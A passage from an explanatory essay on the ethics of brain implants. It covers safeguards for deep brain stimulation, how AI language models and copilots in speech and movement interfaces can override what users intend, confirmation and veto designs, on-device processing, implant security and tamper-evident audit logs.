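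Directives are safer if they name specific behaviour rather than a general change of character, and if they expire unless the patient renews them after some months of treatment. What they authorise also matters, because returning someone to a setting they have lived with is a smaller intrusion than raising the stimulation over their objection. But even a reduction can do harm, and it would have left the man in the 2004 case confined to bed.

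### Deciding at a baseline setting

The doctors in that case asked the patient for his decision when stimulation was not affecting his judgement. The same approach could work for less extreme choices. A clinic could return the user to an agreed baseline, ask whether they want to keep the new setting, and record the answer.

The baseline has to be a state in which the person can think. With stimulation off, someone treated for depression may relapse, and a person with Parkinson's disease may be too uncomfortable to think about much else. For many users, a low but helpful dose of stimulation would be a better baseline than none, so choosing the baseline is a matter of clinical judgement.

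Judgement does not always recover when stimulation stops. *Persistence of Mania After Cessation of Stimulation Following Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* reports a case in which mania outlasted the stimulation. A decision made an hour after doctors switch off the stimulator could still reflect the state they meant to end.

A clinic can ask the user the same question at two stimulation settings, which avoids treating either setting as the user's true self. If the user wants the higher setting at both, their choice does not depend on which is running. If they want it only while it is on, their answers conflict, and the conflict deserves discussion. The German patient would have met half of this test, since he asked for more stimulation while at the lower setting.

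Baseline checks take control away from users who must undergo them before their views are considered. A user who is content must accept worse symptoms for a while to prove that their contentment counts. If they refuse, the clinic must either leave open whether it counts or lower the stimulation against their will. It is reasonable to invite someone who is doing well to compare settings once a year, but checks should be compulsory only if there is evidence of harm.

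### Waiting before an increase

A cooling-off period delays a change until the user has had time to reconsider. The hypomanic phases in the OCD interviews lasted about two days, so a rule against a second increase within a week of the first would outlast them. The German patient could have gone home on 3 volts and repeated his request two weeks later. If he had still wanted a small increase, Synofzik could have agreed to a supervised trial of, say, 3.2 volts. The delay might have kept him in contact with the clinic.

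Waiting works only if the altered state fades. The manic man stayed manic while his settings were unchanged, and the woman with the dial wanted her device back after every break. For her, a short pause seems to have done little except prolong the craving.

The delay should also apply only to increases. A user who must wait a week to pause stimulation has no veto for that week. Where stopping would be dangerous, the user can instead switch immediately to a fixed setting.

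Even a delay on increases in stimulation has a drawback. Someone whose depression returns on a Friday may need more stimulation that weekend. A clinic that makes them wait accepts that they will have several bad days in order to reduce the risk of a bad decision, and the patient might weigh these differently.

### A trusted second person

Relatives noticed the hypomania in the two Parkinson's patients who could not see it themselves. This is the clearest evidence for involving a second person, and arranging it takes little effort. Before surgery, the patient names someone who knows them well, explains what they want that person to watch for, and gives the clinic permission to listen to that person.

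The second person could be allowed to report a concern, request an urgent appointment, block an increase in stimulation or, at most, lower the stimulation directly. This last power would be hard to justify outside an emergency, because a relative could use it to end a family disagreement by altering one person's brain. For example, a husband who had grown used to a withdrawn wife might find her recovery difficult and describe it as a change of personality. Parents might prefer a calmer son to one who argues with them.

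Some patients have nobody suitable to watch their moods, or would rather not have a relative do it. A nurse or an independent advocate could take the role, but would see much less of the patient's daily life. The patient should be able to replace whoever takes the role, provided nobody doubts the patient's judgement at the time. A report from this person should lead to an assessment in which the patient can give their own account.

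### Limits the user cannot widen alone

The last remedy removes some choices from the user entirely, as clinician-set limits already do when users make ordinary adjustments to their own stimulation. The case for such limits is stronger when stimulation feels rewarding, because a person may want more when more would harm them.

Duration needs a limit as well as amplitude. The woman with the dial used long periods of stimulation at 75% of the maximum, with added bursts at full strength, and at the worst times she did this all day. A lower maximum would have prevented the bursts but not the hours of use, which a daily cap like the one on the depression implant would have limited directly. Thirty minutes a day would still have let her use the stimulator for pain, though it may not have been enough to relieve it. Her tampering is also a reason to build such a cap into the implant itself, where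 the user can't change it.

Whoever sets these limits has to decide how good a patient may feel, and leading specialists disagree about what depression treatment is for. Helen Mayberg, a neurologist who pioneered DBS for depression, told Lone Frank in an interview in the Nautilus extract that she brings patients "from minus 10 to 0" and that the rest is up to them. She expects stimulation of the reward system to produce people who demand more and more current. Schlaepfer, who regards the loss of pleasure as the central symptom, has treated depression by stimulating reward pathways and says he has never seen hypomania in those patients. A maximum amplitude chosen by one of them could reflect a theory of depression that the other rejects, and the patient may never learn of the dispute.

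Strict limits can also drive people away. The German patient disappeared from follow-up after his doctor refused his request, so the clinic could no longer check his settings. A limit is easier to accept if the clinic explains it, offers a second opinion and agrees in advance what evidence would justify raising it. The user still needs someone else's agreement to raise it.

### Agency with other people's help

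All these remedies involve other people in decisions many of us would like to make ourselves. On a strictly individual view of autonomy, each one is a loss of control that only the danger can justify. The philosopher Sara Goering and her colleagues Klein, Dougherty and Widge give a relational account of autonomy in *Staying in the Loop* (2017), an article about closed-loop DBS for psychiatric disorders. They worry that automatic adjustment could take the person out of the loop in areas where conscious control seems central to being an agent. But they argue that people ordinarily develop and maintain their agency through relationships with others, and they extend this idea to neural devices.

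If a friend says that you have not been yourself lately and you realise that it is true, you have not handed over your judgement by listening. On this view, the families who spotted the hypomania were helping the two patients exercise control, and a device might also support a person's agency if it helps them act in ways they recognise as their own.

The relational account fits the evidence better than one in which the user alone controls the pause button. It also explains why complete control of the dial did not make the woman free. But relationships can also weaken agency, so the account still needs a way to distinguish a helpful sister from a controlling one. A reasonable test is whether the person can argue back and sometimes win.

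A fixed-rule stimulator fails that test by itself. A friend who suggests that the user is unwell can listen to the user's reasons and withdraw the remark, but an implant that detects gamma power above its threshold will deliver the next burst regardless. The user can argue only with the people who set the threshold. If the user can't feel a mood treatment working, those people would have to start the conversation by regularly asking what the user and those close to them have noticed, and whether the implant should keep treating the same states.

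## Confirming, rejecting and locking AI output in speech and movement interfaces

Interfaces that only record from the brain can't directly alter the judgement behind a user's veto the way a stimulator can. Their users can also usually see or hear what the interface produces. But it is hard to tell how much of that output came from the user, because brain recordings are noisy and designers add AI to supply what the recordings leave out.

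A decoder first estimates from brain activity what the user is trying to say or do. An assistant then completes it by choosing likely words or steering towards a likely target. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) describes a speech system that uses learned models for both steps. A neural network estimates speech sounds every 80 milliseconds, and a language model chooses the words. The words then appear on a screen, and a synthesiser reads them aloud.

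Language models reduce errors but also raise the question of "who said what" (He, Siok and Wang, 2026, *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*).

### How a fluent sentence can replace the intended one

Imagine a woman who wants to tell a friend, "I can't come on Friday". The brain signals for "can" and "can't" are similar, and the decoder favours "can't" by only 3 to 2. The language model, which learned from other people's sentences, rates "I can come on Friday" as three times as likely. The system combines the two by multiplying the odds:

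odds of "can't" = 3/2 × 1/3 = 1/2

"Can" is now twice as likely as "can't", so the interface produces "I can come on Friday". If it also completes messages, it might add "Looking forward to it!" The message is fluent and plausible but means the opposite of what she intended.

Word error rate, the usual measure of accuracy, would barely reflect the problem. It is the number of wrong, missing or added words divided by the number of words in the intended sentence. Before the cheerful addition, one word in five is wrong, a rate of 20%. "I can't come in Friday" has the same error rate, but her friend would understand it.

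Showing the user how confident the system is may not help either. Suppose the language model had rated "can" as 20 times as likely. The combined confidence in "can" would be 93%, even though the brain signals still favored the other word. *From Neurons to Conversation* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at the company Tether Evo, warns that language models may dominate the neural evidence when a system decodes higher-level features of speech, such as meaning. The system could calculate confidence with and without the language model and ask the user when the two disagree.

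### An AI copilot for a cursor and a robotic arm

Movement assistants work similarly, using likely targets instead of likely words. Johannes Lee and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), tested two such "copilots" in three healthy people and one man whose spinal injury had paralysed his legs. Their study, *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. A 2024 preprint by Lee, Lee and colleagues, *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, describes the methods in full.

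Participants wore scalp electrodes, which required no surgery. The paralysed man attempted to move his left leg, his right leg or both, or kept still, and the decoder translated these into left, right, up and down. In the cursor task, he had to reach one of eight targets in a circle and stay on it for half a second.

The cursor copilot was a model trained in simulation. It estimated the probability of each possible target from the decoded movements and adjusted the cursor's velocity accordingly at every time step. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes this as inferring what the user intends, which in practice meant choosing between nine known positions, the eight targets and the centre.

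With the copilot, the paralysed man hit 3.9 times as many targets per minute and the healthy participants 2.1 times as many, according to the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*. The preprint reported slightly larger gains of 4.3 and 2.3 times. Most of the improvement came at the end of each movement. The median time between first touching a target and settling on it fell from 4.74 seconds to 0.05 seconds, while the time to reach the target did not change significantly. This suggests that users still brought the cursor to the target but the copilot did most of the fine positioning.

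The division of work between user and copilot was clearer with the robotic arm. A camera and an object-recognition model located coloured blocks and the crosses where they belonged. The user steered the arm, which automatically gripped a block once it came within 2.54 cm and released it at a similar distance from a cross. Without the copilot, users had to hold the arm in position to grip or release. The table shows how often participants moved one block to the right cross.

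| Participant | Without copilot | With copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed man | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| Healthy participant 1 | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Healthy participant 2 | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Healthy participant 3 | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

Some accounts make the arm results sound better than they were. The almost fourfold improvement that Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis* reports for tasks such as moving a cursor or operating an arm comes from the cursor task. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* gives the paralysed man a 93% success rate in a longer task with four blocks. According to the preprint, 93% is the share of blocks that ended up in the right place after he had been able to correct mistakes. His median time for four blocks was 392 seconds, compared with 136 seconds for the healthy participants.

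The supplement to the published paper also reports that two other people with spinal injuries never tried the copilot because their signals weren't clear enough in a one-day test that covered only leg movements. Other actions might have worked, but the evidence that copilots help paralysed people comes from one man whose signals were suitable.

### How much control the copilot held

The copilot's share of control can't be described by a single percentage, because the cursor copilot influenced every movement, while the arm copilot left the route to the user and took over the grip. To avoid picking up a block, the user had to keep the arm at least 2.54 cm away from it. If the arm picked up the wrong block, the user could carry it back to where it had started. After each grip or release, the arm could not grip or release again for five seconds, which gave the user some time to steer away.

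Undoing a mistake works well with toy blocks, where it takes a few seconds. If the arm had knocked over a cup of hot tea, putting the cup back would not have helped. An assistant that handles such objects needs to let the user refuse a grip before it happens.

An off switch for the assistant is useful only if the interface still works without it. Without the assistant, the paralysed man would have been slower with the cursor but could still have hit some targets, whereas with the arm he would have gone back to 0 successes in 32 attempts. He would have faced much the same choice as a patient who can stop a stimulator but not pause it.

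The list of possible targets also limits the user. Someone who wanted to leave the cursor in an empty part of the screen might find the copilot kept pulling it towards a target. Lee and colleagues suggest that the system becomes an ordinary interface for tasks without fixed goals, such as free drawing, but the user or the software then has to recognise the kind of task.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that shared control may reduce users' autonomy and frustrate them. Speed alone does not show whether a copilot is worth having. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* cites earlier work in which users preferred more control, although highly autonomous systems can outperform direct control through a brain interface.

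### Decoding words the user did not mean to say

A speech interface may produce output when the user didn't intend any. Most speech systems require users to try to speak, which is tiring for people with paralysis. Kunz and colleagues studied whether users could imagine speaking instead. Their four participants had electrodes in the motor cortex and had lost intelligible speech through a stroke or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS).

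Three participants used imagined speech to produce sentences in real time. With a 50-word vocabulary, their word error rates ranged from 14% to 33%. Two participants also tried a 125,000-word vocabulary, with error rates between 26% and 54%. The participants preferred imagining speech because it took less physical effort, but imagined speech also made it harder to separate what they wanted to say from what they were only thinking.

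Kunz and colleagues then looked for inner speech they had not asked for. Two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, and a decoder that could output only number words produced higher numbers as the count went on. In another test, the researchers asked them to think of something verbal, such as a film quotation. The ordinary large-vocabulary decoder produced an average of 22.3 words for one participant and 9.3 for the other. When the researchers told them to clear their minds, it still produced 5.8 and 4.6 words.

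Most of this output was gibberish, and Kunz and colleagues did not publish it because they doubted its accuracy and were concerned about privacy. They could not decode complete, intelligible sentences from free thought. For now, a language model turning a few stray words into a plausible sentence is probably a greater risk to a user than an accurate transcript of their thoughts.

### Trying to speak as a switch

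The effort to speak can itself act as a gate. Kunz and colleagues found that brain activity during attempted speech differed from activity during imagined speech by a fairly consistent shift, whatever the word. If *c*A is the average pattern for attempted speech and *c*I the average for imagined speech, the shift has the direction

*v* = (*c*A − *c*I) / |*c*A − *c*I|

The researchers call this the motor-intent dimension. When they removed it from the data, a decoder still identified the words about as well but was much more likely to confuse attempted with imagined speech.

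The shift also appeared in a man with ALS who could move only his eyes. People who cannot make a sound may therefore still be able to signal their intention to speak by trying to speak.

To use this difference, the team trained a decoder on both kinds of speech and labelled all the imagined sentences as silence. In tests on stored recordings, the decoder largely ignored imagined speech and kept most of its accuracy on attempted speech. The researchers have yet to confirm this in live use. This method needs no extra command, but users must make the physical effort that imagined speech was meant to spare them.

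### An imagined password

Kunz and colleagues built a keyword lock for users who prefer imagined speech. The interface produces no output until the user imagines saying "chittychittybangbang", which the team chose because people would rarely think it by chance.

One participant, a woman with ALS, tested the lock in real time. She imagined 40 sentences, each once with the keyword in front and once without. The lock responded correctly in 79 of the 80 trials (98.75%). This figure measures only whether the system produced output when it should have. Once unlocked, the system had a word error rate of 43.45% with a 50-word vocabulary, so the lock was much more reliable than the speech decoder.

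The test was also easier than daily life. Half the sentences began with the keyword, and the researchers built the language model to expect that proportion. Outside the laboratory, nearly all of a person's inner speech should leave the interface locked. The test included 40 trials without the keyword, which is too few to measure rare failures. Even if none had opened the lock, the true rate of false openings could be as high as about 7%. At a rate of 1%, someone with 500 private inner sentences a day would accidentally unlock the interface about five times a day.

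Using the lock also takes effort. The keyword has 14 speech sounds, one more than the researchers' example sentence, "I need good music". In the test, it came before every sentence the participant wanted to output. Unlocking the system once for a whole conversation would be easier but would leave stray thoughts exposed until it locked again. That approach would need a dependable way to relock, such as a second keyword or a time limit.

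A locked interface must keep decoding to recognise the keyword. The lock stops words from reaching the screen or loudspeaker, but the system can still store them. Protection against storage depends on where the decoding takes place and what the device keeps.

### Checking each sentence

A gate controls when the interface may produce output, but it cannot check whether a sentence is right. The woman who meant "can't" would have unlocked the interface deliberately and still sent the wrong message. Designers can let users check individual sentences or actions in several ways.

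A muscle-triggered switch uses a movement the person can still make, such as a blink or a cheek twitch. Clausen and colleagues argued for a veto using the example of a robotic hand that had such an override, based on eye movement. Because the switch does not rely on the brain decoder, it can still work when the decoder fails. Its error rate depends on the muscle and the person. Spasms could trigger it by accident, and a disease such as ALS may take the movement away.

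A confirmation step shows the user one sentence and waits for a yes. The interface can instead show a ranked list of alternatives, where "I can come" and "I can't come" might appear side by side. This makes the crucial difference easy to see, but the user has to read the list. The intended sentence may not be on it, so the list must include a "none of these" option.

An interface could detect errors without a deliberate response from the user. When people notice a mistake, their brains often produce a characteristic electrical response within about half a second. A classifier could look for that response and cancel the last word or movement. This works only if the user notices the mistake and the classifier can find a brief response in a noisy signal. A classifier that is wrong too often will cancel output the user wanted.

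An invented example shows the trade-off between errors and user effort in these methods. Suppose an interface produces 100 sentences, 20 of them wrong, and reads the user's yes or no correctly 95% of the time. If it requests confirmation only for doubtful sentences, the user must check 30, including 16 of the wrong ones. The error detector catches 80% of wrong sentences but also rejects 20% of correct ones.

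| Method | Responses the user must make | Wrong sentences sent | Correct sentences blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Confirm every sentence | 100 | 1 | 4 |
| Confirm only doubtful sentences | 30 | About 5 | About 1 |
| Cancel automatically on an error response | 0 | 4 | 16 |

Confirming every sentence is the safest option but requires 100 responses. The automatic veto requires none but blocks as many correct sentences as wrong ones. It would be more useful if the interface asked the user about the 32 sentences the detector flagged instead of blocking them automatically. About 5 wrong sentences would still get through, but the interface would block only about 1 correct one.

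Ranked alternatives could work better or worse than simple confirmation, depending on how often the list includes the right sentence. When it does, the user can correct a mistake with one choice instead of starting again.

### Varying assistance by uncertainty and stakes

*Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Nagarajan, September 2026) proposes a supervisory layer that chooses between three modes, so that the AI asks the user only when there is good reason to. In fast mode, the AI completes words or smooths movements without asking. In guarded mode, it may show its confidence, offer ranked alternatives or request a quick confirmation. In slow mode, it requires explicit approval, does nothing or returns control to the user.

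Nagarajan writes the choice of mode at time *t* as

*m*t = *π*(*E*t, *U*t, *S*t, *F*t, *G*t)

where *π* is the rule for choosing. Its inputs are the decoder's evidence (*E*), the uncertainty (*U*), the stakes (*S*), the user's state, such as fatigue (*F*), and the goals that the user or clinician has set (*G*). The interface could complete "thank you" immediately but ask before sending "I agree to the operation", even if it was equally sure of both.

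The proposal is also meant to prevent a problem that Nagarajan calls neuroadaptive overfitting. An assistant that keeps adapting to its user may get better at something easy to measure, such as speed, while serving the user's lasting goals less well. The test is whether, as the assistance changes,

Δ*P* > 0 while Δ*G* < 0

where *P* is short-term performance and *G* is now a measure of a lasting goal that the researchers chose in advance.

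Suppose a speech interface learns from the suggestions its user accepts. Correcting a sentence takes her half a minute, so she lets small mistakes pass. The software counts each uncorrected mistake as a success and begins to complete her sentences more freely. Over three months, the interface improves by its own measure and her speed rises from 30 to 45 words a minute, but the share of messages she says express what she meant falls from 90% to 75%.

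If the software had completed too much from the start and never changed, Nagarajan would call the problem over-assistance instead. To separate either problem from poor decoding, she suggests comparing different kinds of assistance on the same decoded brain signals. Researchers could process one recording with the decoder alone, then with ordinary completion, and then with completion that responds to uncertainty. Any difference in the results would come from the assistance.

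The proposal is untested, and Nagarajan gives no error rates for confirmation or ranked alternatives. Researchers would still have to set the thresholds between modes for each use.

Judging the stakes of a message may be the hardest part. "I can't come on Friday" could cancel a coffee or a hospital appointment. Software that treated the hospital message as trivial would choose fast mode when the user needed to check it. A user could reduce this risk by listing the kinds of messages that always need approval, such as those about money, consent or medical care.

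Nagarajan treats fatigue as a reason for caution, but also values fast assistance because it makes an interface less tiring. A tired user may want more help but be less able to check it. Some users may reasonably choose speed anyway, and Nagarajan accepts that slower assistance is not always better.

The right amount of help can also depend on what the interface is for. Someone using a robotic device to relearn a movement after a stroke may need to struggle a little, because too much assistance can remove the effort and errors they learn from. Nagarajan would have the device keep some of the difficulty, even if the patient completes fewer movements that day.

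### What users of current implants can turn off

Brain stimulators come with patient manuals, but there appears to be no comparable published list of the AI functions that users of commercial implants, such as those from Neuralink or Synchron, can turn off or reject. It is therefore hard to tell whether a user can disable word completion or movement assistance while keeping the basic decoder.

In the trial that Kunz and colleagues drew on, a cable connected each participant's implant to the recording equipment. Unplugging the cable stops the recording whatever the software is doing, but a participant who cannot use their hands needs someone else to do it. Wireless implants have no cable to unplug, so their users rely on the software to recognise a stop command or on another person to switch the system off.

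In Neuralink's prototype with the AI agent Grok, the agent acts only after the user addresses it. Once Grok controls the computer, the user also needs a way to interrupt it. Even a reliable stop command could not recall an email already sent, so the agent would also have to ask before taking any step the user could not undo.

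## On-device processing and records the user can check

The worry with a speech interface is that a computer outside the body will keep too much of what it decodes. A stimulator's algorithm can run entirely inside the implant and send nothing to a company, but the user then needs some other way to find out what it did.

### The three layers of the RNS System

Marks and colleagues describe three layers in NeuroPace's RNS System, the epilepsy implant that stimulates when it detects a chosen pattern: an embedded layer in the implant, a monitoring layer outside the body and a database layer on the internet. The implant applies its fixed rules by itself. The patient collects its data by holding a wand over it, and a tablet called the remote monitor sends the data over Wi-Fi to the company's Patient Data Management System. Clinicians use this database when they build and adjust detectors.

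| Decision | Who or what makes it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to stimulate now | Implant | Nothing outside the implant |
| Whether stimulation has reached a cap | Implant | Nothing outside the implant |
| Whether to shut down after a serious fault | Implant | Nothing outside the implant |
| Whether the detectors need changing | Clinician | Mostly recordings the patient has uploaded |
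| How to improve detection for future patients | Researchers and the company | Data from many patients |

If the patient's internet connection fails for a week, treatment continues as before, but the clinician can't see how it is going. The system therefore runs locally from moment to moment but depends on remote data over weeks and months.

Accounts differ on how much control the upper layers have over the implant. Marks and colleagues write that researchers can use data from many implants to revise the control policy and deploy it through the monitoring layer. They also expect some AI analyses in the database to become controllers that act more slowly than the implant but have far more computing power. NeuroPace's patient manual describes a more limited arrangement, in which the doctor adjusts the settings at office visits and the home monitor stores no therapy settings. Marks and colleagues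 are probably describing what the design allows rather than current practice, since elsewhere they refer to the "potential to update the system in the future".

If clinicians become able to load new settings remotely, patients could lose an informal safeguard, because they would no longer need to be in the room when the settings change.

### A speech interface that decodes on a cart

Speech interfaces need much more computing. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a 45-year-old man with ALS who used a speech and cursor interface at home for more than 3,800 hours. Electrodes in his motor cortex send signals through a cable to networked computers on a cart in his bedroom or living room. Learned models on those computers turn the signals into words and cursor movements.

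Nearly everything that makes the interface useful happens outside his body. If the cart fails, he loses the interface, whereas an RNS patient with a broken tablet still receives treatment. His care partners need about 20 minutes each day to connect and start the equipment. He can then use it for up to 19 hours without further help.

The cart is still in his home, so decoding can happen outside an implant without using the cloud. But keeping the computers at home does not by itself keep his words private. For the study, the researchers analysed 183,060 of his sentences, nearly two million words of conversation with family, friends and colleagues. He could switch on a "privacy mode" when he did not want the system to record, and the researchers could not analyse those periods.

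Neuralink's implant also relies on an outside computer, but connects to it wirelessly. According to Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update*, electronics in the implant process signals from 1,024 electrodes and transmit them to an app, which decodes them into actions such as cursor movements. The implant compresses the data and sends them over Bluetooth, according to Scientific American's *What It's like to Live with a Brain Chip*.

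### Why so much work leaves the implant

An implant turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat, so one in the skull must use little enough power to avoid warming the brain. *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from Yale University, reproduces a survey of eight designs that treats 15 milliwatts as the safety limit. Six of the designs stay below that limit, but an early Neuralink design with 3,072 channels does not.

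In a non-rechargeable implant, the battery limits power use more tightly than heat does. Drawing 15 milliwatts for a year would use about 131 watt-hours, roughly the capacity of nine phone batteries. NeuroPace estimates that its current implant lasts 10.8 years at medium settings, so it must draw much less than 15 milliwatts. Neuralink's implant recharges through the skin, which eases the energy limit but not the heat limit.

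Memory and wireless capacity limit what an implant can keep or send. The survey lists eight recording channels for the RNS System, each with 250 samples a second and 10 bits per sample:

8 × 250 × 10 = 20,000 bits per second

The early Neuralink design, with 18,600 samples a second on each channel, would produce

3,072 × 18,600 × 10 ≈ 571 million bits per second

At these rates, a full day of RNS recording would fill 216 megabytes, which the Neuralink design would produce in three seconds. Even with 1,024 electrodes, the same sampling would produce about 190 million bits per second, while Bluetooth carries a few million at most. The implant therefore has to discard or compress most of the signal before anything leaves the body, and the discarded data can't be recovered from any later record.

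The amount of computing depends on the algorithm. A threshold test takes a few operations, but a speech decoder has to search a vocabulary of more than 125,000 words. Engineers are gradually fitting more computing into implants. HALO, a research design in the same survey, processes 96 channels and performs seizure prediction, movement decoding and encryption on less than 15 milliwatts. It is still far from being able to run a language model.

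### What local processing can and cannot prevent

Local processing keeps treatment going when a connection fails. It also limits bulk collection, because a company cannot sell, lose or hand over recordings that never leave the implant. The RNS implant can hold up to 32 minutes of brain recordings, about 2% of a day. Frequent uploads weaken this protection, since short samples can add up to a long history in the database.

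Local processing also makes some kinds of remote interference harder. If the implant accepts commands only over a link that works within an inch or so, an attacker in another country can't send commands to it directly. They would have to compromise a computer that the clinic or company trusts.

None of this helps if the rule in the implant is wrong. In the invented case of the woman whose beta readings drifted away from her thresholds, every step took place inside her body without outside interference, but the same rule would have worked no worse on a server.

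Local processing also does not protect the user from a harmful update from the manufacturer. Companies can attach a digital signature to an update, which lets the device check who issued it and whether anyone has altered it since. A valid signature does not show that the change is good for the user or that the user agreed to it. *When Thoughts Go Digital* (2026), an article by the law firm Cooley, points out that even a wired implant depends on updates.

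NeuroPace's home monitor separates feature updates from urgent security updates. Patients can install either kind immediately or wait until they shut the tablet down. These updates apply to the monitor, but the distinction would be worth extending to the algorithm in an implant. A patient could then accept a security repair without accepting a new way of deciding when to stimulate. Companies would have to keep the two kinds of update separate in practice, though sometimes a repair requires a change in the algorithm.

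Learned decoders are also vulnerable to adversarial stimuli, which are changes to what a person sees or hears that are designed to make a decoder produce the wrong output. Schroder and colleagues cite research on such stimuli. Running the decoder on an isolated device doesn't prevent the problem, because the misleading signal reaches it through the user's own brain.

### Security recommendations

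Schroder and colleagues want manufacturers to deliver software updates without surgery, check them at each stage of delivery and let the device return to a stable version if installation fails. They also recommend encrypting data that leave the brain. Separate logins would let one person view data and another change settings. They say patients should be able to block or reset a login and control when their implant can connect to a network.

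These precautions are sensible, though the threats they guard against are hypothetical. The cited attacks on medical devices are mostly demonstrations by researchers, such as one in 2011 that took over an insulin pump. The warning about a hack that disorients a whole population is much more speculative than the case for checking updates.

They also cite the survey as evidence that seven leading products on the market did not encrypt data, but several of the seven were laboratory designs, and the survey dates from 2020. NeuroPace's 2025 manual describes encryption of the monitor's hard drive and its internet connection to the database.

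Some of the recommendations conflict with other safeguards. Turning off the connection reduces the risk of an attack, but may also delay the upload the clinic needs to detect a fault. Blocking a login could stop a stranger from changing the settings, but it could also stop an emergency doctor from doing so. To counter attacks on learned models, Schroder and colleagues propose that the device stop making decisions when it detects a suspicious input and ask the patient what to do next. A patient who can communicate only through the decoder would need another way to answer.

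### What the devices keep

The RNS implant keeps three kinds of record, and each lasts for a different time.

| Record | How much the implant keeps | A question it could help answer |
|---|---|---|
| Brain recordings | Up to 32 minutes | What did the signal look like before this stimulation? |
| Hourly event counts | 28 days | Were there more events this week than last week? |
| Time-stamped events | 1 to 2 days | What did the implant detect at 3:10 last night? |

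Suppose a patient feels strange at 3:10 on Monday morning but does not collect the data until Thursday. The hourly count may still show a lot of activity around that time, but the exact times will probably be gone, and the brain recording will remain only if its priority was high enough to keep the implant from overwriting it. NeuroPace's advice to collect data every day therefore matters for investigating complaints as well as for routine care.

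Card and colleagues' speech system kept a much more detailed record. After the interface decoded each sentence, the participant rated it and could correct it on screen. He judged 53.3% of sentences completely correct, corrected another 12.9% and rated 26.1% mostly correct, which leaves about 8% that he considered wrong. In the sentences he corrected, he changed 12.7% of the words.

He could check this record because he knew what he had meant to say, whereas an epilepsy patient has no comparable knowledge to check a detection against. A speech log is also more intrusive, because a full record of the decoder's behaviour includes the user's private conversations. Privacy mode protects those conversations, but if the system produces a damaging sentence while recording is off, the user may have no evidence of how it arose.

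### What patients can see and obtain

An RNS patient does much of the work of collecting the data but sees little of it. The monitor's home screen shows when the patient last collected data and when the tablet last sent it, and warns when the implant's battery needs replacing. The doctor reads the recordings in the database, which Marks and colleagues say authorised clinicians and researchers can access at any hour.

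After a successful upload, the monitor deletes the patient's health information. This is good protection if somebody steals the tablet, but it leaves the patient without a copy at home. To see the recordings, they have to ask someone with access to the database.

Clinicians can learn a great deal from a device's stored recordings. NeuroPace's *Monitor Patients Remotely* promotes them as a way to follow seizures "without relying entirely on patient seizure diaries". In NeurologyLive's *New Platform Helps Interpret Neuromodulation Data*, a clinician says a report showed her when one patient's epileptic activity was high, so she advised that the patient's husband do more of the night-time work. The advice may well have helped, but it also shows that a record of brain activity can reveal how a household divides its chores. In both examples, the clinician uses the record to check on the patient,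 who has no equivalent view for checking the device.

Percept patients are in a similar position. The implant stores a history of the chosen brain signal, averaged over ten-minute periods, for up to about two months. Clinicians can view this history on their tablet and export it as a data file. The patient handset doesn't appear to let patients browse it, so they depend on the clinic to show them the graph or give them the file.

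### What an auditable log should contain

An auditable log needs enough detail for someone to reconstruct a decision and identify who was responsible for it. The invented entry below records the moment on Friday morning when the woman with drifting beta readings woke up stiff and slow.

| Field | Entry | What it lets a reader check |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | Entry 48,211, Friday 07:30:00 | Whether any entries are missing |
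| Sensed value | Beta power 21.6, no signal fault detected | What the implant measured |
| Algorithm version | Dual-threshold rule, version 3.2 | Which rule applied |
| Settings and limits in force | Thresholds 20 and 30; 1.8 to 2.8 mA | What the clinician had allowed |
| Command | No change | What the algorithm decided |
| Delivered stimulation | 1.8 mA, 60 µs, 130 pulses per second | Whether the hardware followed the command |
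| Last change to settings | Clinician's login, 14 days earlier; upper threshold from 28 to 30 | Who changed what, and when |
| Check code | A short code linked to the previous entry | Whether anyone has altered the record |

Anyone can confirm from this entry that the implant followed its rule. The reading of 21.6 was between the two thresholds, so the current should have stayed the same, and it did. The device appears faultless from this entry alone.

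She can see the fault only by comparing this entry with Monday's entry for the same time, which shows a reading of 36 and a current of 2.8 mA. Her symptoms were the same on both mornings. A useful log would therefore include a daily summary, such as the share of time stimulation was at each limit. Friday's summary would show that the current never rose above its lowest level.

With such a summary, Benjamin Stecher could have checked his claim that his stimulator often dropped to its lower limit, even without understanding beta power.

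Recording every reading would use a lot of memory. Percept's dual-threshold mode takes five samples a second, so at 100 bytes per entry the log would grow by 43 megabytes a day. If the implant instead wrote a summary every ten minutes and a full entry whenever the current or a setting changed, a day with 60 changes would need 204 entries, or about 20 kilobytes. The summaries are essential because a log of changes alone would show almost nothing on a day when the problem was that the current and settings stayed the same.

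A learned model needs a more detailed record than a threshold rule. With a threshold rule, an investigator can work out the correct command by hand from the reading and the thresholds. To repeat a neural network's decision, the investigator also needs its input and the exact version of the model. Card and colleagues' speech decoder recalibrated itself continuously in the background, and the team upgraded it several times, so a log that gave only the product's name would not identify which version produced a particular sentence.

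Schopp, D'Imperio and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Meaningful Explainability for NeuroAI*, propose some of these records for future brain stimulators. Their design would record what an AI model recommended and when a clinician overrode it. It would also record any change a patient made to the sensors, since a gap in the data could otherwise mislead people who analyse it later. They want to avoid cloud storage where possible, but would ideally record brain signals around the clock, which would be difficult given the limited power and memory of present implants. They have illustrated the clinician's dashboard with dummy data but have not yet tested it in patients.

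### Protecting the record from later changes

A log is weak evidence if the company or clinic can quietly rewrite it after a complaint. One common protection is to link the entries with check codes. The device calculates each new code from the previous code and the new entry:

*C*new = *H*(*C*old, *E*)

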